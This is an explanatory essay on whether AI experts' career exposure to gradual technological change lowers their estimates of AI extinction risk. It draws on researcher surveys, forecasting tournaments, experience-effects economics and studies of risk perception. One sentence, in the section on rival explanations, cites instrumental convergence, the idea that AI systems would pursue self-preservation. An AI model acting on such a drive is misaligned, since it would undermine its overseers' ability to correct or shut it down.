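# How personal experience with past technologies shapes expert AI risk judgments

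## What is the claim that experience shapes AI risk estimates?

AI researchers disagree widely about whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Both know the field well, so ignorance of AI probably doesn't fully explain the gap. One proposed explanation is that people who spent their careers watching technology improve in small, manageable steps may expect AI to improve the same way, and so may worry less.

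Suppose two experts read the same briefing on current AI systems, then estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. One has designed computer chips for thirty years. Each generation of chips was somewhat better than the last, and her team found and fixed its faults before the next came along. She answers 0.5%. The other joined a machine-learning lab in 2020 and, within a few years, saw language models do things he had not expected to see for decades. He answers 15%. Their careers might explain the difference, since nothing in the briefing does.

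### The claim, stated so that it could be false

Among comparable experts, more exposure to incremental change goes with lower risk estimates, and the exposure is part of the cause.

Career exposure here means how long a person has worked, in which fields, and how fast the technology in those fields changed. Incremental change is improvement in steps small enough that people can notice and correct problems along the way. "Comparable" experts have roughly equal knowledge of AI and answer the same question at about the same time.

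The first half of the claim describes a pattern, and a good enough survey could refute it by finding no such pattern or the reverse one. The second half is harder to test. It implies that the same chip designer would give a higher risk estimate today if she had spent her thirty years in a field that changed abruptly. Nobody can assign careers at random, so the evidence will always be indirect. The second half is also modest, since it would still be true if exposure explained only a tenth of the gap between the two experts.

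Incremental progress can be fast. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows roughly 33,000-fold in thirty years. The chip designer has therefore seen more total change than almost anyone, but she has seldom seen a discontinuity, a jump in a technology's performance far ahead of its earlier trend.

Versions of this idea long predate AI. Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* opens with a line from the chemist Antoine Lavoisier's writing against the phlogiston theory of burning: "The human mind gets creased into a way of seeing things." In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a researcher with ten years in the field attributes his colleagues' lack of worry to "cultural and historical" causes, including several cycles of hype that had come to nothing by 2012. His colleagues learned from those cycles that promised progress fails to arrive. That lesson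 could lower a risk estimate, as could the chip designer's lesson that progress is steady.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* contains the closest match to this claim. It reports on a 2023 project in which people who disagreed about AI risk spent eight weeks trying to find out why, and it describes the skeptics as "somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly". That describes what the skeptics assumed but doesn't explain why they assumed it, and their careers are only one possible source. The worried participants reasoned from what happened to large mammals after humans arrived on their continents, an example that doesn't come from work experience.

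A person can also reach the skeptics' assumption from books. Amar Bhidé, a business scholar, argues in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI* that warnings of catastrophe ignore how gradually technologies from telephony to vaccines developed. Whether that argument holds depends on the historical record, regardless of his career. In *Experience Effects* (2016), the economist Ulrike Malmendier writes that traditional models of decision-making treat living through an event and being told about it as equivalent, and she asks whether the two affect choices differently. The claim about AI experts depends on there being such a difference.

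### Four things "experience" can mean

The claim concerns the pace of technological change a person has witnessed, which is distinct from career length, age and generation of entry. Career length is the number of years someone has worked. It doesn't always match age, because some people change fields or start late. Age may also matter for reasons unrelated to technology, since a 70-year-old and a 25-year-old have different personal stakes in the year 2100. Generation of entry is the period in which someone trained, with its textbooks, teachers and fashions.

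The first three are easy to record and hard to pull apart. For someone with an unbroken career,

career length = year of the survey − year of entry.

Statistical adjustment cannot separate the effect of career length from the effect of year of entry within a single survey, because everyone answers in the same year and one determines the other. If researchers with twenty-five years of experience gave lower risk estimates in 2023, the cause could be the length of their experience or something about training in the late 1990s. Repeating the survey helps only partly, because events between rounds may shift everyone's answers.

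Pace is in principle easier to isolate, because it varies between people who match on everything else. Someone who entered aircraft-engine design in 2000 and someone who entered genome sequencing that year have equal career lengths and belong to the same generation, but they have watched their technologies change at very different speeds. A study of such pairs would test the claim fairly directly. The usual measure is much cruder. Field, for example, recorded years of professional experience in machine learning, which is career length in a single discipline. That measure would not show whether a respondent with five years in machine learning had spent the previous twenty maintaining databases.

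### Risk estimates and timeline forecasts

A risk estimate is a stated probability that AI causes a defined catastrophe, such as human extinction, by a given date. A timeline forecast is a stated date or probability for AI reaching some capability. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey of experts, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked separately how soon high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would come, which risks the respondents saw in it, and how fast they expected things to develop. Later surveys of AI researchers define HLMI strictly, as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

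The two kinds of forecast are connected. If a catastrophe can happen only once AI has reached some level of capability, then

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(capability in time) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given the capability in time).

A timeline forecast bears on the first factor. Suppose two people both put that factor at 80%, but one thinks the chance of catastrophe is then one in a thousand and the other thinks it is one in ten. Their risk estimates are 0.08% and 8%, a hundredfold difference despite identical timelines. Some skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project argued along these lines, saying that an AI would need strong physical capabilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe harm.

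A career could affect either factor. The chip designer might think that the capability will take longer than people say, or that engineers will catch the dangerous faults as they always have. Finding that veterans forecast later dates would be evidence of the first effect but not the second, which is probably more central to the claim. Timeline evidence is therefore useful, but only as indirect evidence about risk.

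Risk estimates also differ because researchers define the catastrophe differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces one question from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The question covers human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. For the 2023 project reported in full in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked about extinction or "unrecoverable collapse" by 2100. Collapse meant a world economy under $1 trillion a year, or a population under one million, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under the permanent control of machines would count as a catastrophe under the first definition but not the second, so two experts with identical expectations could give quite different numbers.

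### Rival explanations

Even if people with long exposure to incremental change do give lower risk estimates, several other explanations would also fit that pattern.

Estimates could differ by career even if no career changed anyone's mind, because people choose their fields. Someone who already finds talk of doom implausible may settle into chip design, while someone already alarmed by AI may go into safety research because of that alarm. This is called a selection effect. Recruitment for a study can add further selection. Field warned that experts with an existing interest in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited by opinion. Their skeptics had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and they expected their worried participants to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. That is a sensible way to study how a disagreement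 works, but it cannot show how common either view is in any profession. To rule selection out, a researcher would want estimates from before people entered their fields, or at least repeated estimates from the same people.

Field's preferred explanation is familiarity with the arguments. He asked respondents how well they knew ideas such as instrumental convergence, the proposed tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, including self-preservation. He thinks some skepticism may come from never having encountered this literature. The chip designer may have spent thirty years reading about other subjects, so long experience with technology and low familiarity with the arguments could easily go together. The obvious test is to compare people who know the arguments equally well but differ in experience. However, familiarity may be partly a result of concern,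 because worried people have more reason to read about AI risk.

Money and standing could also affect experts' risk estimates. An engineer whose salary depends on selling AI has a reason to judge it safe, and a safety researcher whose grant depends on the danger has the opposite incentive. If incentives explain the pattern, estimates should depend more on experts' current employers than on their experience with past technologies, and should shift when they change jobs.

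The remaining rival explanation, that the two experts differ because they know different things, is the most awkward because it overlaps with the claim. Some of that knowledge has nothing to do with the pace of change. The younger man may understand how developers train language models, and the chip designer may understand what it takes to build the hardware they run on. But some of it may come from experiencing incremental change. Field quotes the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt on an "engineering" approach to AI safety, which draws on existing and past systems, and a "philosophy" approach, which relies more on reasoning about the limit of very advanced ones. If thirty years of working on chips taught the designer to trust the first approach, then her experience did lower her estimate, and it may have done so by teaching her something true. That would be consistent with the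 claim, which is that experience affects risk estimates, not that it biases them.

### What would follow if the claim were true

Inferring that a belief is false from how someone came to hold it is the genetic fallacy. An example is dismissing someone's view that AI is safe because she spent her career in chips. Either the chip designer's 0.5% or the younger man's 15% could be exactly right, whatever experience led to it.

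The origins of a belief can still matter, and the philosopher Katia Vavova explains when in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016). She begins with G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is, while Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

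Vavova illustrates her answer with a simpler case. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that half of the videos contained hidden cues that pushed viewers toward one reading of the data. You cannot dismiss the message by recalling how compelling the data looked, because they would also look compelling if the cues had worked. You now have evidence of an even chance that you were tricked, which is more than the bare possibility that everyone faces. Her rule is that you must revise your confidence to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it does not rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule, under which people must revise unless they can independently establish that they are reliable,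 because it leads to skepticism about nearly everything.

The chip designer's thirty years of watching engineers catch faults are real evidence about technology, so her career is not much like a hidden cue. The open questions are whether she gives those years more weight than someone who had only read about them would, and whether chips belong in the reference class for AI, the set of past cases used to estimate a base rate. A finding that people in general overweight what they have lived through would be an independent reason of the kind Vavova has in mind. It would also count against the younger man, whose sample is much shorter and no less vivid, and it would not settle how far either of them should change their estimates.

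If a thousand engineers give low risk estimates because they had the same sort of career, their agreement gives an outsider much weaker evidence than a thousand separate judgments would. It is closer to a single observation, that technologies of this sort have been manageable so far, repeated a thousand times. The same is true of a thousand worried people who all entered the field during the same boom.

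### Surveys and tournaments

Most of the relevant evidence comes from researcher surveys and forecasting tournaments. In a survey, people who work on AI each answer a questionnaire once. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about a tenth replied. Surveys can reach thousands of researchers and include questions about their backgrounds. But respondents may think only briefly about a question on extinction, and nobody will score their answers soon.

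In a forecasting tournament, a smaller group works for weeks or months, writes down reasons, and usually competes for rewards. The main one here is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes its 169 participants as either domain experts or superforecasters. Domain experts took part because they knew a subject, which in discussions of this topic usually means AI or AI risk. Superforecasters were included for their record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions.

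We can't infer a person's career from the label "domain expert" or "superforecaster." The XPT's domain experts included well-published AI researchers, but Rosenberg and colleagues note that they also included graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology and generalists from think tanks. Some of these experts may never have built an AI system. A superforecaster may be a retired engineer with forty years of the relevant experience, or may have none.

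The evidence for superforecasters' accuracy is also limited. Most of it, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, covers geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, and in one large project the average question stayed open for 214 days. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The claim about careers has a more basic problem, which is missing data. Surveys tend to record years in the field, and tournaments record which group a person belongs to, so researchers usually have to guess from one or the other what pace of change that person worked through.

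## How does lived experience change judgments of risk?

Long experience can lower a risk estimate without any bias. Suppose that a certain kind of industrial accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, whatever happened the year before. The probability that an engineer works for 40 years and never sees one is

0.99^40 ≈ 67%.

At a risk of 1% a year, about two engineers in three would retire after 40 years without having seen the accident, so a career without one is poor evidence against a risk that low. It is fairly good evidence against a high risk, because at 5% a year only about 13% of engineers would get through 40 years without an accident.

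Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns a record like this into an estimate. If an event has happened s times in n trials, and every possible probability seemed equally likely at the outset, then the chance that it happens on the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

| Quiet years | Chance of so quiet a record if the true risk is 1% a year | Yearly risk under Laplace's rule |
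|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 1/7, or 14% |
| 10 | 90% | 1/12, or 8.3% |
| 20 | 82% | 1/22, or 4.5% |
| 40 | 67% | 1/42, or 2.4% |

A newcomer who has seen five years without an accident and a veteran who has seen forty can both apply Laplace's rule of succession correctly, and the newcomer's estimate of the risk will be six times as high.

That gap depends heavily on where the two started. Before any evidence, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half, which is absurdly high for a disaster, and the newcomer has had few years of evidence to lower it. If both instead start from 1 in 100, and hold that view as firmly as if they had already counted 98 quiet years, their estimates become 1/105 and 1/140, or 0.95% and 0.71%, and the gap nearly disappears.

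The newcomer can also look up the records from the 35 years before he arrived. He has no good reason to ignore them, and once he counts them, his estimate matches the veteran's. The veteran's longer career justifies a different estimate only if the veteran knows something that isn't in the records, such as how close each fault came to causing an accident. If well-informed people's estimates still depend on which years they lived through, they are probably giving those years too much weight.

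Both calculations assume that the quiet years came from the same process as the years ahead. If a machine can cause a disaster only above a certain level of power, and no machine has yet reached that level, then forty quiet years were certain whether more powerful machines turn out to be safe or deadly. Those years are therefore no evidence either way. Whether AI resembles earlier technologies closely enough for their record to count is a dispute about reference classes. Extinction is harder still to judge from experience, because no expert could have lived through one, only through smaller failures and recoveries.

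### Rare events learned from experience

A parent who reads about the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough learns that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterward. A doctor can read the same figure, but if she has vaccinated 5,000 children, there is a 70% chance she has never seen it happen. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) uses this vaccine to introduce the difference between learning about a risk from a description and learning about it from experience.

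They gave 100 students at the Technion, a university in Israel, choices between pairs of gambles for small sums of real money. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, and each click drew one payoff from the hidden gamble behind that button. These students could click as often as they liked before deciding which gamble to play for money. Each student faced three of the six problems. In the three problems below, payoffs are in points.

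| Gamble | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading | Chose the gamble after clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |

In every row, the students who had clicked chose as if the rare outcome (winning nothing, in the first row) mattered less than its probability warranted. In the last row, which is the most like a disaster, twice as many students accepted the chance of a large loss when they had learned about it by clicking. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

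Small samples explain much of this. The median number of draws was only 15 per problem, and on average 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the large loss, all twelve students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the thirteen who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also influenced choices more than early ones. The payoffs in the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, while those in the first half predicted 59%.

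Small samples mislead different people in different directions. If the yearly risk of an accident is 1%, then over 40 years 67% of engineers see none, 27% see one and 6% see two or more. Their average experience matches the true rate, but most of them have seen fewer accidents than that rate predicts. A survey that reports the median answer would therefore reflect the majority who saw no accident, even if every engineer reasoned sensibly from what she had seen.

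Psychologists then disagreed about whether the students had misjudged anything. According to Barron and Ursino's *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013), Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that the gap came from sampling error. On that view, a student who never sees the rare outcome is reasoning correctly from an unlucky sample, and a fuller record would correct her judgment. Barron and Ursino argue that the effect goes beyond sampling error. A 2018 meta-analysis by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, which pooled choices by more than 6,000 people, found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but that some of it remained in studies that had almost eliminated sampling error.

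People may come to discount a rare loss even when they know the odds. In another experiment, people repeatedly chose between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They preferred the certain loss at first, but came to prefer the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback. This is some reason to think an expert who has read about a danger could still discount it after enough uneventful years.

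However, these experiments fit the claim about AI experts only loosely. They measured choices, whereas a risk estimate is a stated probability, and Hertwig and colleagues point out that people could state a probability accurately and still choose as if it were lower. The students who read the odds were also biased, since they chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than the odds they had read. If that tendency carries over, someone who knows about AI catastrophe only from written scenarios may overestimate the risk, just as the veteran underestimates it.

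### Near misses

A career without disasters may still include several near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert failure, and they suspected that people count such events as successes. In their first study, students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure.

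In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same failure data but gave only one group information about near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

A near miss can be a reason for more caution. Suppose a chemical plant has had ten gas leaks, each with a 1-in-10 chance of meeting a spark. The chance that none causes an explosion is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If none does, the plant has no explosions on its record, but a manager who also counts leaks knows that the next ten will probably cause an explosion unless someone fixes the pipes.

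The same ambiguity affects the chip designer from the earlier example, whose low estimate rests partly on her memory that engineers always found the faults in time. A fault found in a routine test is evidence that the testing works, but one that a colleague happened to notice the night before production is evidence of a gap in the testing. If she remembers both as faults they caught, thirty years of incremental change could leave her more confident than her record justifies.

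Near misses may affect an expert's confidence more than her estimate of the risk. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the statistical risk they calculate, and concluded that near misses lower the first without necessarily lowering the second. If so, experience could affect how much an expert worries about AI, or which precautions she supports, without much changing the risk estimate she gives in a survey.

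### How much weight lived years get

Experiments with buttons last only minutes, so they are limited evidence about experience built up over a career. The best-developed research on experience over decades comes from economics. *Depression Babies*, by Malmendier and Nagel, used surveys of American households from 1964 to 2007 and found that people who had lived through poor stock-market returns were less likely to own stocks. Those who did own stocks put a smaller share of their savings into them. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for age, year, income and wealth.

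Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, set out a learning rule for people who forecast inflation from their own lives. In simplified form, each new observation moves a person's estimate part of the way toward it:

new estimate = old estimate + (θ / n) × (new observation − old estimate),

where n is the number of observations in that person's lifetime so far. The parameter θ (theta) controls how much recent observations count. If θ is 1, the rule produces an ordinary average of everything the person has lived through. If θ is greater than 1, recent observations count for more and early ones fade. In the full version, people learn how long bouts of high or low inflation tend to last as well as the average rate.

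This rule is unusual because n depends on age. A statistician would use all the available history, so n would be the same for everyone and everyone would react alike. Using a survey of American consumers, Malmendier and Nagel had earlier estimated θ at 3.044 for quarterly data. A 30-year-old has lived through 120 quarters, so a surprising quarter moves her estimate by about 2.5% of the surprise, compared with about 1.3% for a 60-year-old.

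Malmendier and Nagel's stock-market study used a slightly different formula with much the same effect. They estimated that the 2008 crash made up 6.7% of the lifetime experience of someone who was 30 in 2009, about twice its share in a plain average. Its share falls to 3.8% when that person is 40 and 1.7% at 60, about the same as any single year's share in a plain average at that age. They calculated that the crash would lower the share of 30-year-olds who own stocks by about 6 percentage points, from roughly 20%, and the share of 60-year-olds by about half as much.

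Applying the rule to technology is speculative, but it would predict that veterans change their minds more slowly than newcomers, whether the news is good or bad. With one observation a year and θ set at 3, a surprise in the chip designer's thirtieth year would move her estimate a tenth of the way toward what she had just seen, while a surprise in a colleague's sixth year would move his halfway. Veterans would still adjust fairly soon, because eight years of rapid progress would outweigh the thirty slow years before them. With a plain average, that would take more than thirty years.

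Another finding is harder to reconcile with the claim, which requires lessons from one technology to carry over to another. Past stock returns affected how people invested in stocks but not whether they bought bonds, and past bond returns affected only bonds. Malmendier (2021), in *Exposure, Experience, and Expertise*, describes experience effects in general as highly specific to their domain. If the chip designer's thirty years of experience taught her only about chips, she should be no calmer about AI than anyone else. Whether the lessons carry over might depend on how she classifies AI. She has more reason to apply what she learned from computing if she regards AI as another computing product than if she regards it as something new.

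### Central bankers

Ordinary investors may not know much financial history, but members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, know the history of inflation about as well as anyone and get forecasts from professional staff. If knowledge removed the effect of living through events, committee members should not show that effect.

Malmendier and colleagues examined 7,350 votes from 659 meetings between March 1951 and January 2014. For each member, they used the learning rule to calculate an inflation forecast from the inflation in that person's lifetime. They then compared members at the same meeting, who had the same current data. The members' calculated forecasts typically differed by only about 0.1 percentage points. A forecast higher by that amount added 1.2 percentage points to the 4.0% base chance that a member would dissent in favor of tighter policy, and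 took 0.8 points off the 2.4% base chance of a dissent in favor of looser policy.

Votes could reflect a dislike of inflation rather than a belief about it, so the researchers also looked at the inflation forecasts that members submitted for reports to Congress between 1992 and 2004. On average, members forecast as if they had put 37% of the weight on their own lifetime experience and the rest on the staff forecast. These results are closer to the claim about AI than the gambling experiments are, because forecasts are stated beliefs. Relying on experience may have made the forecasts worse. Malmendier and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Romer and Romer that the committee's departures from the staff forecast reduced accuracy, but Romer and Romer did not trace those departures to anyone's experience.

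The study separates the content of a person's experience from its length. The results held when the researchers adjusted for age, years on the committee, field of study and highest degree. The gap between young and old members also changed direction. In the late 1970s, lifetime experience implied higher inflation forecasts for the youngest members, because the recent high inflation made up more of their lives. From the mid-1980s it implied lower ones, because they adapted faster to low inflation. A simple effect of aging would not reverse. Nagel (2026) writes in *Experiences, Expectations, and Asset Prices* that differences between age groups in surveys closely match the shifting pattern the model predicts. For AI, this suggests looking for a gap between veterans and newcomers that changes with the recent pace of progress, which would be harder to explain by age alone.

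Henry Wallich, a Federal Reserve governor from 1974 to 1986, had a far more extreme history than the other members. He was born in Germany in 1914 and lived through the hyperinflation of the early 1920s. At the Fed, he dissented 27 times, more than anyone else in its history, and nearly always in favor of tighter policy. Wallich is only one example, though. Malmendier also quotes John Barry, who wrote a best-selling history of the 1918 influenza pandemic, on living through Covid-19. Barry said he had expected another pandemic, but "having it hit you is something quite different."

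Even the central banker study inferred people's experiences from their birth years and a price index rather than asking what they remembered. Training may matter too, since *Perceived FOMC* (Bordo and Istrefi, 2018) links members' policy leanings to their education as well as to when they were born. The larger limitation is that the study concerns inflation, which has risen and fallen many times and which the government reports every month. The study is good evidence that expertise doesn't remove the influence of personal experience on judgments about a familiar quantity, but it is much less clear how strong that influence is for a catastrophe that has never happened.

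### Scientists judging earlier technologies

Studies of nuclear waste, chemicals and nanotechnology are closer to AI in subject, but they are less useful for understanding the effects of experience. They mostly compared people by discipline or employer, and either could be a proxy for several factors.

The largest of these studies, *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993), compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Scientists' employers also mattered, independently of their field. Those at universities or in state and local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organizations or in private research laboratories.

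*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a government-funded report from 1991 by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same survey, with the same number of scientists. The scientists belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science and lived in Colorado or New Mexico. About 25% of them thought that the permanent storage of nuclear waste carried "extreme" risk or "a lot of" risk, compared with 56% of the general public in those states, who were surveyed separately by telephone.

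These differences between fields may reflect experience, but they may also reflect what people in each field know and why they chose it. A physicist may have spent years working safely with radioactive material behind shielding, while a biologist may have spent years studying what radiation does to cells. The survey measured discipline and employer, so we can't use it to determine how much either of them learned from working with radiation.

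Research on chemicals removes some of this confusion by comparing people within one discipline. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed toxicologists and members of the public in the United States. It found large differences between the two groups, but also differences among toxicologists in industry, universities and government. The toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on human health, a central question in their field. *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, a later survey of British toxicologists, found that those in industry viewed chemicals more favorably than those in universities. *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) found that the technical judgments of toxicologists in Canada varied with their affiliation, gender and general worldview.

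Toxicologists share a discipline, so it cannot explain the differences between them, but incentives, selection and experience all could. Experience might matter because a company toxicologist, for example, may have seen hundreds of products pass safety tests. Measuring how quickly people's views shift after they change jobs would help distinguish the effects of incentives from those of experience, because a new salary takes effect at once while experience accumulates gradually.

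The nanotechnology research bears most directly on the proposed mechanism because it recorded people's reasons. Physics Today's *the larger world of nano* describes interviews that Maria Powell, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, conducted with nanoscientists, mostly physicists and chemists. None said they were particularly worried about the risks. They were frustrated that the public and the media treated nanotechnology as new and therefore risky, when people had been working on it for many years.

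In a 2007 paper, Powell compared "upstream" scientists, who develop nanomaterials, with "downstream" scientists, such as toxicologists and epidemiologists, who study effects on health and the environment. Most of the upstream scientists did not think nanotechnology posed new or substantial risks, while most of the downstream scientists worried that it might. Much of the disagreement came from differing views on whether nanotechnology was new. Decades of ordinary chemistry can count as evidence of safety for an upstream scientist who regards nanotechnology as a continuation of that work, but not for a downstream scientist who regards it as new.

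This is what we would expect if familiarity with gradual progress makes people calmer. But the study relied on in-depth interviews at one American university, and it compared scientific roles rather than lengths or kinds of exposure. The reasons people give for a view are also not always what caused it. The upstream scientists may have been calm because they were invested in the technology, and may have mentioned its long history because that was the best argument available. Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem when veterans and newcomers work in different fields or for different employers.

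### When experience earns trust

Experience sometimes makes people better judges of risk. Hertwig and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors used disease base rates properly when they had learned them from their own patients, but not when they had read them as numbers. Whether we should defer to an experienced expert depends largely on what she had the chance to learn in her work.

Daniel Kahneman documented errors in human judgment, while Gary Klein studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Chess players and experienced nurses can meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or forecast distant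 political events usually don't, however much experience they have.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls learning environments "kind" when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" when it is missing or misleading. His best-known example of a wicked one is a doctor in the early twentieth century who had a reputation for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor examined patients' tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease. Every correct prediction strengthened his confidence, so more experience of that kind would only have made his judgment worse.

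Kahneman and Klein add that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, and that one person can be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others. A therapist, for example, learns within seconds how a patient reacts to a remark but may never find out how the patient is doing ten years later. She could be excellent at judging immediate reactions and poor at judging long-term outcomes, yet feel equally sure of both.

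The chip designer in the earlier example learns from tests within weeks whether her team has missed a fault, so her sense of how often engineers catch faults in chips probably deserves trust. The younger researcher finds out within months whether a new model can do what he expected, so he may be a good judge of what the next one will do. Neither has ever had feedback on a forecast of human extinction. Their work can still give them evidence on that question, such as how a particular failure began and what stopped it, but because their intuitions about extinction are untested, they would have to set out that evidence for other people to check.

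## Do AI researchers with longer careers judge the risk differently?

AI researchers with long careers don't seem to expect human-level AI much earlier or later than newcomers do. It is less clear whether they give lower risk estimates. Several surveys recorded both career length and how dangerous respondents thought AI was, but the published results mostly relate career length to timeline forecasts.

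### The 2023 AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the largest of these surveys. In October 2023 it emailed people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and offered them $50 to complete a survey that took about 15 minutes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses.

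Neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI to arrive. With 1,714 usable forecasts, a large effect would probably have shown up. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia, however, expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

Grace and colleagues compared extinction estimates by employer, region and how much respondents had already thought about the subject, but not by time in the field. The main extinction question, which set no deadline, went to 1,321 respondents. Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates.

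| Group | Median estimate of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |
|---|---|
| Works in academia | 5% |
| Works in industry | 5% |
| First degree in Asia | 10% |
| First degree in North America or Europe | 5% |
| Had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue | 9% |
| Had thought "little" or "very little" about it | 5% |

The medians for academia and industry are both 5%, which is weak evidence against the rival explanation that people judge AI safe because they earn their living from selling it. The evidence is weak because, if most people answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, many of them could give a different answer without changing the median.

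Region could be a rough stand-in for exposure to technological change. Someone who studied in China in the 2000s probably saw everyday technology change faster than someone who studied in Europe. But region could also reflect culture, teaching or how people read the question, and the survey doesn't separate these. If newcomers are more likely than veterans to have studied in Asia, a comparison by career length that ignores region would mix the effects of region and career length.

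The gap between 9% and 5% has a similar problem. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think a lot about the subject because it already worries them. Veterans have also had more years to think about it, which could raise their estimates, while having seen decades of steady progress could lower them. A simple comparison by time in the field might then show no difference.

Two tables in the survey's preprint contradict each other. In one, 71% of respondents who had thought more about the issue gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. In the other, both groups have a median of 5% for the same outcomes, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The first table also conflicts with the overall result that 38% of respondents gave at least 10%, because if the table were right, only about 26 of the remaining 970 or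 so respondents could have done so. Anyone who wants to quote the 71% should check it against the published paper or recalculate it from the responses.

Grace and colleagues came closest to comparing risk views by career length when they checked whether people who answered their survey differed from those who ignored it. They looked up the gender, region, PhD start year, citation count and employer of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, then tested whether these traits were related to the respondents' beliefs about when HLMI would arrive or how it would turn out. Most showed "minimal influence". The exceptions they name are that women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, and that people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner.

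PhD start year is not among the exceptions, so it probably had no strong relationship with views of the outcome. This is the most relevant result in the paper, because within one survey PhD start year roughly measures career length. But Grace and colleagues don't give a number for it, and a sample of 369 could easily miss a weak relationship.

Senior researchers were also less likely to take part. Among people with 1,000 citations or more, the response rate was only 69% of the rate for everyone invited. If the senior researchers who didn't respond were mostly those who don't take the subject seriously, the survey would make senior researchers look more worried than they are.

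### How much acceleration respondents had seen

Survey respondents also named the area of AI in which they had worked longest and judged whether it had progressed faster in the second half of their time there than in the first. Most thought it had. Their answers are a closer measure of career exposure than a count of years, because they reflect what people saw happen in their own area.

The median respondent had worked in that area for only five years. Someone who started in 2018 would compare roughly 2018–2021 with 2021–2023, while someone who started in 1993 would compare the years before 2008 with the years after it. The years after 2008 include the whole rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, so nearly anyone with a career that long would report acceleration. The answers therefore partly reflect career length.

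Comparing people who started in the same year would avoid this problem. Suppose one researcher started in machine translation in 2013 and another started that year in an area that changed little. If people like the first gave higher risk estimates than people like the second, that would be evidence that the pace of progress matters separately from career length. It would not be conclusive, because someone who is already worried about AI may be more likely to remember its progress as accelerating.

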